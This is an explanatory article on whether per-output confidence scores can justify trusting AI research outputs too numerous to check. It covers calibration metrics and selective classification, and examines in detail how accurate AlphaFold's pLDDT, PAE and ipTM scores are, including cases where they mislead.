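# Confidence scores on individual AI research outputs, and whether they can justify trust in results too numerous to check

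## What does a confidence score on each output add to an average accuracy?

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely one output of a predictive system is to be right, or how large its error is. The 70% in a forecast of "70% chance of rain" is a confidence score. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a score called pLDDT for every residue, or building block, of a protein. An average accuracy describes a whole collection of outputs without distinguishing among them. This difference matters little unless outputs arrive faster than people can check them.

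Theoretical computer science faced that problem in 2026. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee wrote that AI tools had made it much easier to generate papers on important open problems without understanding them, and it expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027. The public list STOC posted in November 2026 had 1,665. The final number may be lower because, under its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC treats any paper without an explanatory video by November 16 as withdrawn. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the committee's 99 members would have about 17 papers to read. The increase was larger in machine learning. By the committee's figures, submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 12,000 for 2025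 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

STOC responded by ending anonymous submission, capping each author at five papers and requiring a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes. The stated aim in its call for papers is to "encourage high-quality submissions". *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, interprets the changes as designed more to limit the deluge of AI-generated papers. The rules provide no estimate of whether a particular proof is right. Even if the committee knew that 80% of the submitted proofs were correct, it would know roughly how many were wrong but not which ones.

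### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose 80% of 100,000 outputs are right, meaning that they agree with the ground truth, the independently established answer. System A gives every output a score of 0.80. System B gives 60,000 outputs a score of 0.98 and the other 40,000 a score of 0.53. In B's higher-scoring group, 58,800 outputs are right, and in its lower-scoring group, 21,200 are right. The total is 80,000, the same as for A.

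Both systems are calibrated, which means that for every score *t*, a fraction *t* of the outputs with that score are right (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). System A meets this condition at the only score it uses, and System B meets it at both of its scores.

The usual way to test calibration is to sort outputs into bands by their score and compare, band by band, the average score with the share that turned out right. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points fall below it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, supply a real example. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within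 its reach, state a probability of success for each, and then try to settle them. After the team had removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

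Every band is overconfident. The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solved problems, and the model solved nine.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of outputs in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\,\right|$$

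Here *N* is the number of outputs, *n_b* is the number in band *b*, and the two barred terms are the average score and the share of correct outputs in that band. The ECE is 0.513 for the 87 conjectures. It is zero for both system A and system B, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The two systems differ in discrimination, which is how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. System A produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. In system B, 73.5% of the right outputs are in the upper group and 94% of the wrong ones are in the lower, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84. The conjecture forecasts reached 0.714 even though they were wildly overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues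 also report that four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of 0.75 or more were successes (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). With only nine successes in total, these figures are rough.

A measure that responds to both properties came out of meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau at a time when forecasters could not agree on a scale of goodness for their forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong:

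$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

System A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 and system B scores about 0.11, where lower is better. Since both are perfectly calibrated, B's whole advantage comes from giving above-average confidence to outputs that are more likely to be correct and below-average confidence to those that are less likely to be.

Another system, C, has good discrimination but bad calibration. It sorts the outputs into the same two groups as B but gives the upper group a score of 0.99 and the lower group 0.90.

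| System | Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.98 for 60,000; 0.53 for 40,000 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.99 for 60,000; 0.90 for 40,000 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

C has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is much easier to repair than A. Anyone who checks a fair number of C's outputs against ground truth will find that those scored 0.90 are correct 53% of the time and those scored 0.99 are correct 98% of the time. Replacing C's scores with these measured rates turns C into B. A can't be repaired this way because it gives every output the same score, which doesn't distinguish the outputs more likely to be correct from the rest.

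Rabanser and Papernot prove in general that any correction that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of outputs a user would accept at a given volume, and therefore the error rate within that set. They also tested corrections on image classifiers. The most widely used one, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It reliably lowered the ECE but barely changed the quality of selection, which it can affect only by reordering a few cases. Averaging five independently trained networks improved selection the most, because averaging changes which outputs score highest. A fall in ECE alone therefore doesn't show that the scores have become better at finding errors.

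Scores that are calibrated over a whole collection can also be wrong for parts of it. Suppose half of the 100,000 outputs are short programs, of which 95% are right, and half are long ones, of which 65% are right. System A's score of 0.80 matches the average accuracy, but it is too low for the short programs and too high for the long ones. Someone who uses only the long programs will find that 35% are wrong, not the 20% that the score implied. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that scores be calibrated within many such subgroups. Rabanser and Papernot connect it to a practical test, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the original score does, the score omits usable information.

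### Accepting some outputs and checking the rest

With system B, a user can accept the 60,000 outputs scored 0.98, tolerate about 1,200 errors among them, and send the other 40,000 for checking. With system A, the user must accept everything, check everything, or choose at random which outputs to check. Accepting 60,000 of A's outputs at random would let through about 12,000 errors.

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a character-recognition machine to decide which outputs to accept. The rule is to accept an output when its probability of being right is above a threshold and to reject it otherwise. For any given error rate, this rejects as few outputs as possible. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between how often a system errs and how often it declines to answer.

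Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly, so the error rate can be calculated from the scores without ground truth. Each of the 60,000 outputs that B accepts has a 2% chance of error, which gives 1,200 expected errors. Real systems only estimate their probabilities, and the same calculation on system C's scores would predict 600 errors. Better discrimination lets the user get a better set of accepted outputs, but the user also needs calibrated scores to know how good that set is.

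El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the terms that later work uses. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts. Risk is the average loss on those outputs, or in the simplest case their error rate. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too, and the curve relating the two is called the risk-coverage trade-off. In their example, a user wants as much coverage as possible with an error rate of at most 2%. System B can meet that limit at 60% coverage.

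Rabanser and Papernot add an upper bound against which to judge a score. If a fraction *a* of all outputs is right, a perfect ordering would put every right output ahead of every wrong one. Accuracy among the accepted outputs would then be 100% up to coverage *a*, and *a* divided by total coverage once coverage exceeds *a*. The table gives the number of errors a user would accept in the running example, assuming the user picks at random among outputs with tied scores.

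| Coverage | System A | System B | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 80% | 16,000 | 10,600 | 0 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Past 60% coverage, B's performance drops quickly, because the only information it gives about its lower group is that slightly over half of the outputs are right.

The best threshold depends on what the user wants to hold fixed. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers three versions of the problem: the user can assign losses to errors and rejections, cap the error rate and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise errors. The first is the easiest to work through. Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1 and each undetected error as a loss of *e*. Accepting an output with score *p* then has an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *e*, so accepting is better than checking when *p* is above 1 −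 1/*e*.

Suppose a check always finds an error if there is one. If an error costs as much as 20 checks, the threshold is 0.95. The user of system B accepts the upper group and pays 40,000 to check the rest, plus 24,000 for the errors in the accepted group. The user of system A has no output above 0.95 and pays 100,000 to check everything. If an error costs only as much as two checks, the threshold drops to 0.5, and both users accept everything and pay 40,000. Scores on individual outputs are useful only if they would change what somebody does, which here requires errors to be fairly expensive compared with checks.

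A user whose scores are only estimates has to set the threshold from data. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv start with an existing classifier, a sample of cases with known answers, a target error rate and a tolerated probability of failure. From these they derive a selection rule that keeps the error rate on accepted cases below the target, except with the tolerated probability, while trying to accept as many cases as possible. The guarantee applies only to a single target chosen in advance, a restriction that *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tries to loosen.

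One limit of confidence scores is that a system that must never err may have to reject every output, even under favourable conditions. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how much such a system can accept when the data contain no noise and one of the candidate rules is perfect. The best strategy is to accept an output only where all the candidate rules that fit the training data agree on it. If the list of candidates is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. This guarantee can fail when the list is infinite, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case, using only simple linear classifiers, in which any system that must never err has to reject everything.

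The other limit is that a threshold set on one population of outputs may fail on another. Rabanser and Papernot tested selection on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system than the training images, and on ordinary photographs corrupted by an algorithm to varying degrees. Accuracy fell further below the ceiling as the new images became less like the old ones, and high scores no longer picked out the easy cases. This is a problem for using scores on research outputs, since research tends to move away from cases with known answers.

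### Forecasts, scores and the wording of claims

Writers on AI and research use "confidence" and "calibrated" for several different things. The conjecture study measured forecasts that the model made before it attempted each problem. Such forecasts help people decide where to direct effort, while a score on a finished output helps them decide whether to believe it and can be based on the output itself.

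How accurately a model forecasts its success on problems can differ widely from how accurately it scores its finished answers, even within one experiment. Khaitan and colleagues count 92 problems that were open when the model made its forecasts, with an average stated probability of 0.615. The model produced answers to 11 of them. Nine solved the intended problem, and the other two exploited conditions missing from the written question. For most of the remaining problems, the model recorded partial progress and claimed no solution. A figure of about 0.6 was therefore far too high as a forecast, but would have been too low as a score on the 11 finished answers, which a separate instance of the model had already checked. Eleven answers are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they do show that a model can forecast poorly without being poor at judging finished work, so evidence about one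 ability should not be used as evidence about the other.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean wording a claim no more strongly than its evidence allows. Li divides a scientific claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it applies, and a status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Calibrating the claim means adjusting these parts until the evidence covers all of it. Li also wants each permitted claim to appear next to the stronger one that the evidence does not permit. For example, a drug mechanism that an AI system proposed and a laboratory confirmed in certain cell lines is supported under those conditions, but is not a clinically validated therapy.

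Li's proposal is a conceptual framework that doesn't involve frequencies or measure how often AI systems overstate their results. Nobody can compute an ECE for the word "supported" until someone decides what share of supported claims should turn out to be true. A paper can meet Li's standard without stating any probabilities, and a writer can claim too much on the basis of a well-calibrated score. If someone has measured system B's calibration on outputs of the same kind, a score of 0.98 permits a writer to say that about 98% of the 60,000 results are right, but not that B "verified" them.

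## How does AlphaFold estimate its own errors, and how good are the estimates?

A protein is a chain of residues that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Its structure is a list of the positions of its atoms, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. To find a structure by X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into that map. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single structure takes months to years of work. By then experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known protein sequences. AlphaFold 2, which the paper introduced, takes about a minute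 on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, once it has gathered the sequences of related proteins.

AlphaFold's developers used experimental structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), to train the network both to predict structures and to predict how far its predictions would be from the experimental structures.

### From distances to pLDDT

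pLDDT is an estimate of a quantity called lDDT, the local distance difference test, which measures how well a prediction agrees with an experimental structure. The test compares distances between atoms and not the positions of the atoms, so it works without laying one structure on top of the other. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, a 2025 review, explains the steps. The test takes every pair of atoms that are within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure and finds the distance between the same two atoms in the prediction. It counts how many of these distances match to within 0.5 Å, repeats the count at tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. AlphaFold 2 uses a version called lDDT-Cα, which considers only one atom per residue, the alpha carbon (Cα) in the protein's backbone. For residue *i* it is

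$$\text{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{\Delta\,\in\,\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{\text{number of } j \in N_i \text{ with } |\hat{d}_{ij}-d_{ij}|<\Delta}{|N_i|}$$

where *N_i* is the set of neighbours within 15 Å, *d_ij* is the experimental distance and the *d* with a hat is the predicted one.

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction preserves 10 of the 20 distances to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The lDDT is the average of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, or 77.5. Equivalently, each distance gets full credit if it is off by less than 0.5 Å, three-quarters if off by less than 1 Å, half up to 2 Å, a quarter up to 4 Å and nothing beyond that. An error of 5 Å therefore lowers the score as much as an error of 50 Å. An lDDT of 77.5 is a measure of accuracy, not a 77.5% chance of being right, and the same is true of pLDDT.

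Computing lDDT requires an experimental structure, which most proteins lack. Jumper and colleagues therefore added a small network to the end of the main one and trained it to predict each residue's lDDT from the main network's final internal description of that residue. *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough that rebuilds the system in code, shows that the small network outputs 50 probabilities, one for each two-point band of lDDT from 0–2 to 98–100.

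During training, AlphaFold predicts a protein whose experimental structure is in the PDB, and the training program computes the true lDDT of each residue. The small network then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct band. A probability of 0.5 on the correct band gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0. On average this penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities match how often each band is correct, so training pushes the scores towards calibration, at least on proteins like those in the training data. The penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in the training of the whole system, compared with 0.5 for the main measure of structural error. It applies only to experimental structures with a resolution of 3.0 Å or better. In blurrier structures, the experimenters' errors could be mistaken for AlphaFold's.

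For a new protein, each residue's pLDDT is the average of the 50 band centres, weighted by the probabilities the small network gives them. If the network gives a probability of 0.25 to the band centred on 71, 0.5 to the one centred on 77 and 0.25 to the one centred on 83, the pLDDT is 77. A probability of 0.5 on each of the bands centred on 59 and 95 also gives 77. The published number therefore doesn't distinguish a residue that is almost certainly mediocre from one that is either very good or poor.

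### PAE and ipTM

pLDDT is a local score because lDDT ignores distances over 15 Å. Suppose a protein has two compact parts, or domains, joined by a hinge. AlphaFold predicts each domain perfectly but turns the second one 30 degrees too far. A residue in the second domain 30 Å from the hinge is then 15.5 Å from its true position relative to the first domain. But if all its neighbours within 15 Å belong to its own domain, every distance in the test is right, and its lDDT is 100. Even a perfect estimate of lDDT would give no warning about the hinge.

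Predicted aligned error (PAE) covers this case. *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the position error AlphaFold expects at residue *x* when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue *y*. In the hinge example, aligning the structures on a residue in the first domain leaves no error in that domain and an error of 15.5 Å at the residue in the second. Aligning them on a residue in the second domain does the reverse. AlphaFold estimates this error for every pair of residues, so a protein of 400 residues has 160,000 values. They range from 0 to about 30 Å, according to the Australian Protein Design Initiative's *Scores for assessing predicted structures*. Users normally view them as a square heat map, where two confident domains with an uncertain arrangement appear as two blocks of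 low error on the diagonal, with high error everywhere else.

AlphaFold produces PAE much as it produces pLDDT. A simple layer turns the network's internal description of each pair of residues into probabilities for 64 ranges of error, and training compares these with the actual errors in predictions for proteins whose structures are known. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues give two human proteins as examples. AlphaFold predicts the individual domains of both with confidence, but the PAE between domains is low in only one of them. In the other, the predicted positions of the domains relative to each other should be disregarded.

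A complex of several protein chains raises the same problem, since each chain can be right while the way they fit together is wrong. *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer* (2021) introduced ipTM for this purpose. It condenses the estimated errors between chains into one number from 0 to 1:

$$\text{ipTM} = \max_i \frac{1}{|J_i|}\sum_{j \in J_i} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+(e_{ij}/d_0)^2}\right], \qquad d_0 = 1.24\,(N-15)^{1/3}-1.8$$

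Here *e_ij* is the error at residue *j* after aligning the structures on residue *i*, *J_i* is the set of residues in chains other than *i*'s own, *N* is the total number of residues, and E is an average weighted by AlphaFold's probabilities for the 64 bands. The score is the highest value obtained by aligning on each residue in turn. The related score pTM uses the same formula but also includes the residues in *i*'s own chain.

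For two chains of 200 residues each, *d₀* is 7.2 Å. A residue with no error contributes 1, a residue 2 Å off contributes 0.93, one 7.2 Å off contributes 0.5, and one 20 Å off contributes 0.12. If half of the partner chain is 2 Å off and half is 7.2 Å off at the best alignment, ipTM is about 0.71. If all of it is 20 Å off, ipTM is 0.12, no matter how high the pLDDT of the two chains is.

AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it needed a new way to train its confidence scores. It builds a structure by starting from random positions and removing the noise in many steps. Ordinary training covers only one step at a time, so it produces no finished structure whose errors the confidence network could learn from. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report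 that they also ran the whole process during training, using larger steps to save computation. They then compared the finished structure with the experimental one and trained the confidence network on the differences. AlphaFold 3 gives a pLDDT for each atom instead of each residue.

### Tests against experiment

Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains whose structures the PDB released after the cut-off date for AlphaFold's training data. The line that best fits the results is

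$$\text{lDDT-C}\alpha = 0.997 \times \text{pLDDT} - 1.17$$

On average, a chain with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of 88.6, and one with a pLDDT of 70 had 68.6, which is very good calibration. Individual chains varied around these averages, and the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.76. The correlation between pTM and the quantity it estimates was 0.85.

Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, found a higher correlation between pLDDT and observed lDDT-Cα, 0.97 across 490 predictions of single chains. pLDDT was slightly too low. Their group at the University of Reading had submitted the predictions to CASP15, a 2022 contest in which participants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The 0.97 is hard to compare with the earlier 0.76, because the 490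 predictions cover only 26 proteins and a correlation also depends on how widely the quality of the sample varies. The scores were much worse at ranking alternative predictions, with a true positive rate of 0.34 for agreement with the true ranking, and an independent quality-assessment program did no better. For complexes the correlation fell to 0.67, and the scores were far too high for some of the poorer predictions.

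These correlations compare pLDDT with the quantity it was built to estimate, but most users want to know how far an atom is likely to be from its true position. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. From a six-month period, they took all 215 unique protein structures that experimenters had solved with a technique typical of harder cases. They laid each AlphaFold prediction over the structure in the PDB and measured the distance between matching alpha carbons.

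Some disagreement between structures is normal, because the same protein can crystallise in different arrangements, and contact with neighbouring molecules in the crystal can shift its shape a little. To measure how much is normal, Terwilliger and colleagues made the same comparison for 926 pairs of high-resolution crystal structures with identical sequences but different crystal packing.

| | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
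|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Pairs of crystal structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Position errors rise steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score is informative. Even in the best band, though, the median error and the share of large errors are both twice what they are between two crystal structures of the same protein. Most errors are small but a few are huge, so Terwilliger and colleagues recommend looking at the median together with the share of large errors, rather than at a single standard error.

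Some of the large errors at high pLDDT are hinge errors, which pLDDT was not designed to detect. For pairs of atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, the typical difference between predicted and experimental distances was about 0.1 Å, the same as between pairs of crystal structures. For atoms about 50 Å apart, it was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å for the crystal pairs. Terwilliger and colleagues then bent each prediction smoothly towards the experimental structure, which removes long-range distortion but preserves local detail. This reduced the typical deviation per protein from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. The same treatment reduced the deviation between crystal pairs from 0.6 Å to 0.4 Å. Much of the difference between a good AlphaFold backbone and a crystal structure is therefore gradual distortion and misplaced domains.

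How useful the bands are for finding errors depends on the proteins. In the Terwilliger sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, 10% were between 80 and 90, and only 4% were lower. At the error rates in the table, about 13% of all residues are off by more than 2 Å, and about two-thirds of those are in the top band because most residues are there. Using the four bands as the score and counting errors over 2 Å as wrong gives an AUROC of only about 0.62. Human proteins have a very different mix, with 36% of residues scoring above 90 and 42% below 70. If the same error rates held for them, the AUROC would be about 0.83. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences in pLDDT within each band, the error rates for low scores are based on few residues, and many low-scoring human residues have no fixed position to predict, but it does show that an AUROC measured on one set of proteins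 may not hold for another.

Some of AlphaFold's apparent errors might actually be errors in the experimental structures in the PDB. Terwilliger and colleagues checked this with 102 high-quality electron density maps that they had calculated without using the PDB structures. A prediction that was more accurate than the PDB structure should fit such a map better. The PDB structures had an average correlation with the maps of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions, or 0.67 after bending. In some places the map was unclear and the prediction might have shown a real alternative shape, but overall the experimental structures fit the data much better.

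Terwilliger and colleagues used the same maps to test side chains, the parts that differ from one kind of residue to another and often do a protein's chemical work. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is based on alpha carbons, so it doesn't measure side chains directly. The researchers moved each predicted side chain onto the experimental backbone so that backbone errors would not count against it. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed from the experimental structure by more than 1.5 Å, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The true error rate is probably between these figures. For pairs of crystal structures, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%.

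AlphaFold's developers had already made a compatible estimate. Terwilliger and colleagues report that, by the developers' figures, 7% of side chains with a pLDDT above 90 and 30% of those with a pLDDT between 70 and 90 point at least 40 degrees away from the right direction. At those rates, about 10% of side chains in the new sample would be wrong, given its mix of scores. Users who knew the developers' error rates would therefore have had a fair idea of what to expect, unlike those who took "very high confidence" to mean that every atom was in place.

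The errors also occur in the residues that interest biologists. The publications describing the 102 structures mention 733 residues by name, usually because they matter to the protein's function. The predicted side chain was incompatible with the map for 53 of them, or 7%, the same rate as for side chains in general.

More recently, *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* (Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara, 2025) checked the scores that users download by comparing the public AlphaFold database with experimental structures for 530 proteins. The average pLDDT error was 5.16 points. Among residues with a true lDDT above 90, 90% also had a pLDDT above 90. Among residues with a true lDDT below 50, only 33% had a pLDDT below 50, and 14% had a pLDDT above 90. These bad residues were uncommon in the sample, so they made up much less than 14% of the residues with a pLDDT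 above 90. Some of the test structures are old enough to have been in AlphaFold's training data, so the scores could be less accurate for new proteins.

Verburgt and colleagues also replaced the small network that produces pLDDT. Their version, EQAFold, uses information about pairs of residues, the output of a separate network trained on protein sequences, and the variation among five structures that AlphaFold produces with random parts of the model switched off. The average error fell modestly, to 4.74 points, and the share of bad residues scoring above 90, the worst kind of overestimate, fell by about half, to 7.6%. Rabanser and Papernot proposed testing a confidence score by using a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. By that test, pLDDT leaves out some usable information.

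The evidence on AlphaFold 3 comes mainly from its developers. Abramson and colleagues tested it on 8,856 complexes that the PDB released between May 2022 and January 2023. Accuracy rose with ipTM for contacts between proteins, and for contacts between proteins and DNA, RNA or small molecules. It also rose with pLDDT. In one complex they show in detail, PAE was low for the pairs of chains that AlphaFold 3 had fitted together well and highest for the pairs it had placed wrongly.

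### What the scores made possible

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of experiments, known structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold made predictions for almost all the residues, 58% with a pLDDT of at least 70. The public database, which DeepMind built with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), has since grown to over 200 million predictions. Determining that many structures by experiment would take 50 million years of work, at three months per structure.

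The scores let the database include doubtful parts of structures, which its builders would otherwise have had to leave out or publish with nothing to distinguish them from the good ones. They published whole protein chains of up to 2,700 residues instead of cutting them into domains, although they expected AlphaFold to predict the arrangement of domains less accurately than the domains themselves. Publishing whole chains avoids losing structured regions that nobody has yet identified, and users can consult the PAE plot to judge whether to trust the predicted arrangement.

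EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a guide for users of the database, sorts scores into four bands. Above 90, both the backbone and the side chains are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. Scores from 50 to 70 indicate low confidence, and those below 50 indicate very low confidence. Users can therefore keep the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the rest.

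Crystallographers use AlphaFold's confidence scores to trim a prediction before working with it. X-ray measurements record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases, which researchers also need to calculate an electron density map. In molecular replacement, they find how a similar structure sits in the crystal and borrow approximate phases from it. A predicted structure can serve if enough of it is right, but badly placed loops and tails get in the way. Terwilliger and colleagues trimmed the predictions, used them to find starting phases, and then alternated between rebuilding the model and running AlphaFold again. Of the 215 structures, 102 reached a free *R* of 0.30 or lower. Free *R* measures how badly a model fits X-ray data left out of the fitting, so it checks the result independently of AlphaFold's scores.

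A very low pLDDT can help predict that a stretch of protein is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape, at least until it binds to something else. The score is useful for this even though the coordinates that come with it are worthless. EMBL-EBI gives two reasons for a pLDDT below 50: the region may be disordered, or it may have a definite structure that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. The score alone can't distinguish between the two, so Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advise against reading anything into such regions except possible disorder.

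Scores also help to choose among many attempts at the same structure. AlphaFold 2 runs five trained versions of its network and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. Abramson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 up to 1,000 times on each complex of an antibody and its target, which are hard to predict. Each run started from different random numbers, and they kept the result with the highest ipTM. The quality of the chosen predictions was still improving at 1,000 runs, which would not have happened if ipTM were useless for telling good attempts from bad ones. AlphaFold 2's developers had already used a similar filter during training. They predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences without known structures, kept a high-confidence subset, and trained the network again on a mixture of these and experimental structures, which made it considerably more accurate.

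The right confidence threshold for deciding which experiments to run depends on the purpose. Terwilliger and colleagues give the example of comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may already differ by 2 to 3 Å. A median error of 1.1 Å, typical of a pLDDT between 80 and 90, may do little harm there, but it could ruin an attempt to work out how a drug molecule fits into a protein. If a binding pocket has ten side chains and each has a 7% chance of being clearly wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 52%, assuming the errors are independent. If the PAE between two domains is high, a useful experiment would establish their arrangement without solving each domain again. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating even very confident predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment, especially where the protein interacts with something that AlphaFold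 2 doesn't model, such as a drug or a metal ion.

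## When do structure-prediction scores mislead?

The error rates in the previous section come from proteins whose structures experimenters had solved. The same scores can be much less reliable for other kinds of molecules, in searches where true positives are rare, and for designs selected because they score well.

### Implausible shapes with high scores

AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts a single helix 100 to 300 residues long, often sharply bent, or a beta solenoid, in which the chain winds into a long coil with flat sides. Sarti and Cazals (2026) found in *Fold or flop* that these were the two most common implausible shapes among predictions with unusual packing. Both often have a pLDDT above 70, where users expect the backbone to be right.

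AlphaFold can predict helices where the real protein has no fixed shape. Sarti and Cazals examined 273 proteins that have no structure in the PDB but have regions that experiments have shown to be disordered. In some groups of proteins with similar packing, AlphaFold gave up to 80% of the disordered residues a definite structure, mostly long helices. Anyone who relies on low pLDDT to find disorder would miss such regions. Training probably did little to prevent this error, because AlphaFold learned its scores from experimental structures, which usually lack coordinates for disordered regions.

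pLDDT is a local score, and each short piece of a long helix looks normal. Standard quality checks based on the angles between atoms miss the problem for the same reason. Sarti and Cazals looked at packing instead. For each residue they counted the alpha carbons within 10 Å. Residues inside a compact protein have many such neighbours, while those in an isolated helix have few. Their score, abstraqt, describes a residue by the neighbour counts of the residues around it, finds the 100 most similar cases in a collection of 100,000 labelled residues, and reports the share of those 100 that came from plausible structures.

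Sarti and Cazals compared pLDDT with a packing score on 23,393 AlphaFold predictions for human proteins. In 3,711 of them (16%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a packing score of 0.3 or less. In 480 (2%), at least half did. These counts measure only how often the two scores disagree, and nobody knows how often the packing score is right when they do. Sarti and Cazals considered their labels too unreliable for calculating an AUROC, and some of their examples of implausible structure came from these same predictions.

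In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) tested artificial proteins, each made of a random sequence repeated exactly several times. AlphaFold 2 often predicted with high confidence that these proteins would fold into solenoids, even where this stacked charged residues inside the structure with nothing to neutralise them. AlphaFold 3 did not make this mistake, so running a second program is an easy way to catch it.

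In a 2024 experiment cited by Sarti and Cazals, Alkhouri and colleagues altered five residues of a protein in ways that should make no biological difference. The predicted structure could change drastically, often with little change in confidence. If the real structure is the same for both sequences, at least one of the two predictions is badly wrong, and the similar scores give no way to tell which. The researchers chose these alterations to fool AlphaFold, so the experiment doesn't show how often natural variation has the same effect.

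### New kinds of target

Edmunds and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between pLDDT and accuracy for complexes, but some individual scores were very inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, pLDDT was too high by as much as 0.74 and pTM by as much as 0.65. For some good predictions, pTM was too low by up to 0.32. pTM's overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so a test of the overall difference found no general overestimate. Part of the gap for pLDDT arises because the researchers compared it with an all-atom version of lDDT, which is stricter than the alpha-carbon version.

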